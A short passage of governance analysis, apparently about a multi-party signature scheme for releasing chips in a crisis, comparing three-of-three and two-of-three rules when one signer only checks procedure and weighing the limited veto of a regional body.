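If one signature is procedural and only two signers judge risk, the chips would stop in 91% of crises under three-of-three, compared with 97.3% when all three judge it. False alarms would fall from about 1.5 to one a year. The same arrangement would be dangerous under two-of-three, because the procedural signature would count towards the two required. The chips would then stop only if both of the other signers refused, which happens in 49% of crises. The procedural signature should therefore be a separate requirement that cannot replace a judgment about risk.

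The regional body would still have a limited veto. It could stop the chips if the other signers had approved them without any evaluation, perhaps under government pressure to hurry. It could not object to a bad test that everyone had carried out according to the rules, so whoever wrote the procedure would hold much of the real power. They would also have to decide which omissions justified a halt. A missing evaluation might be serious enough, but if the minutes were late, the body should probably sign and publish a complaint.
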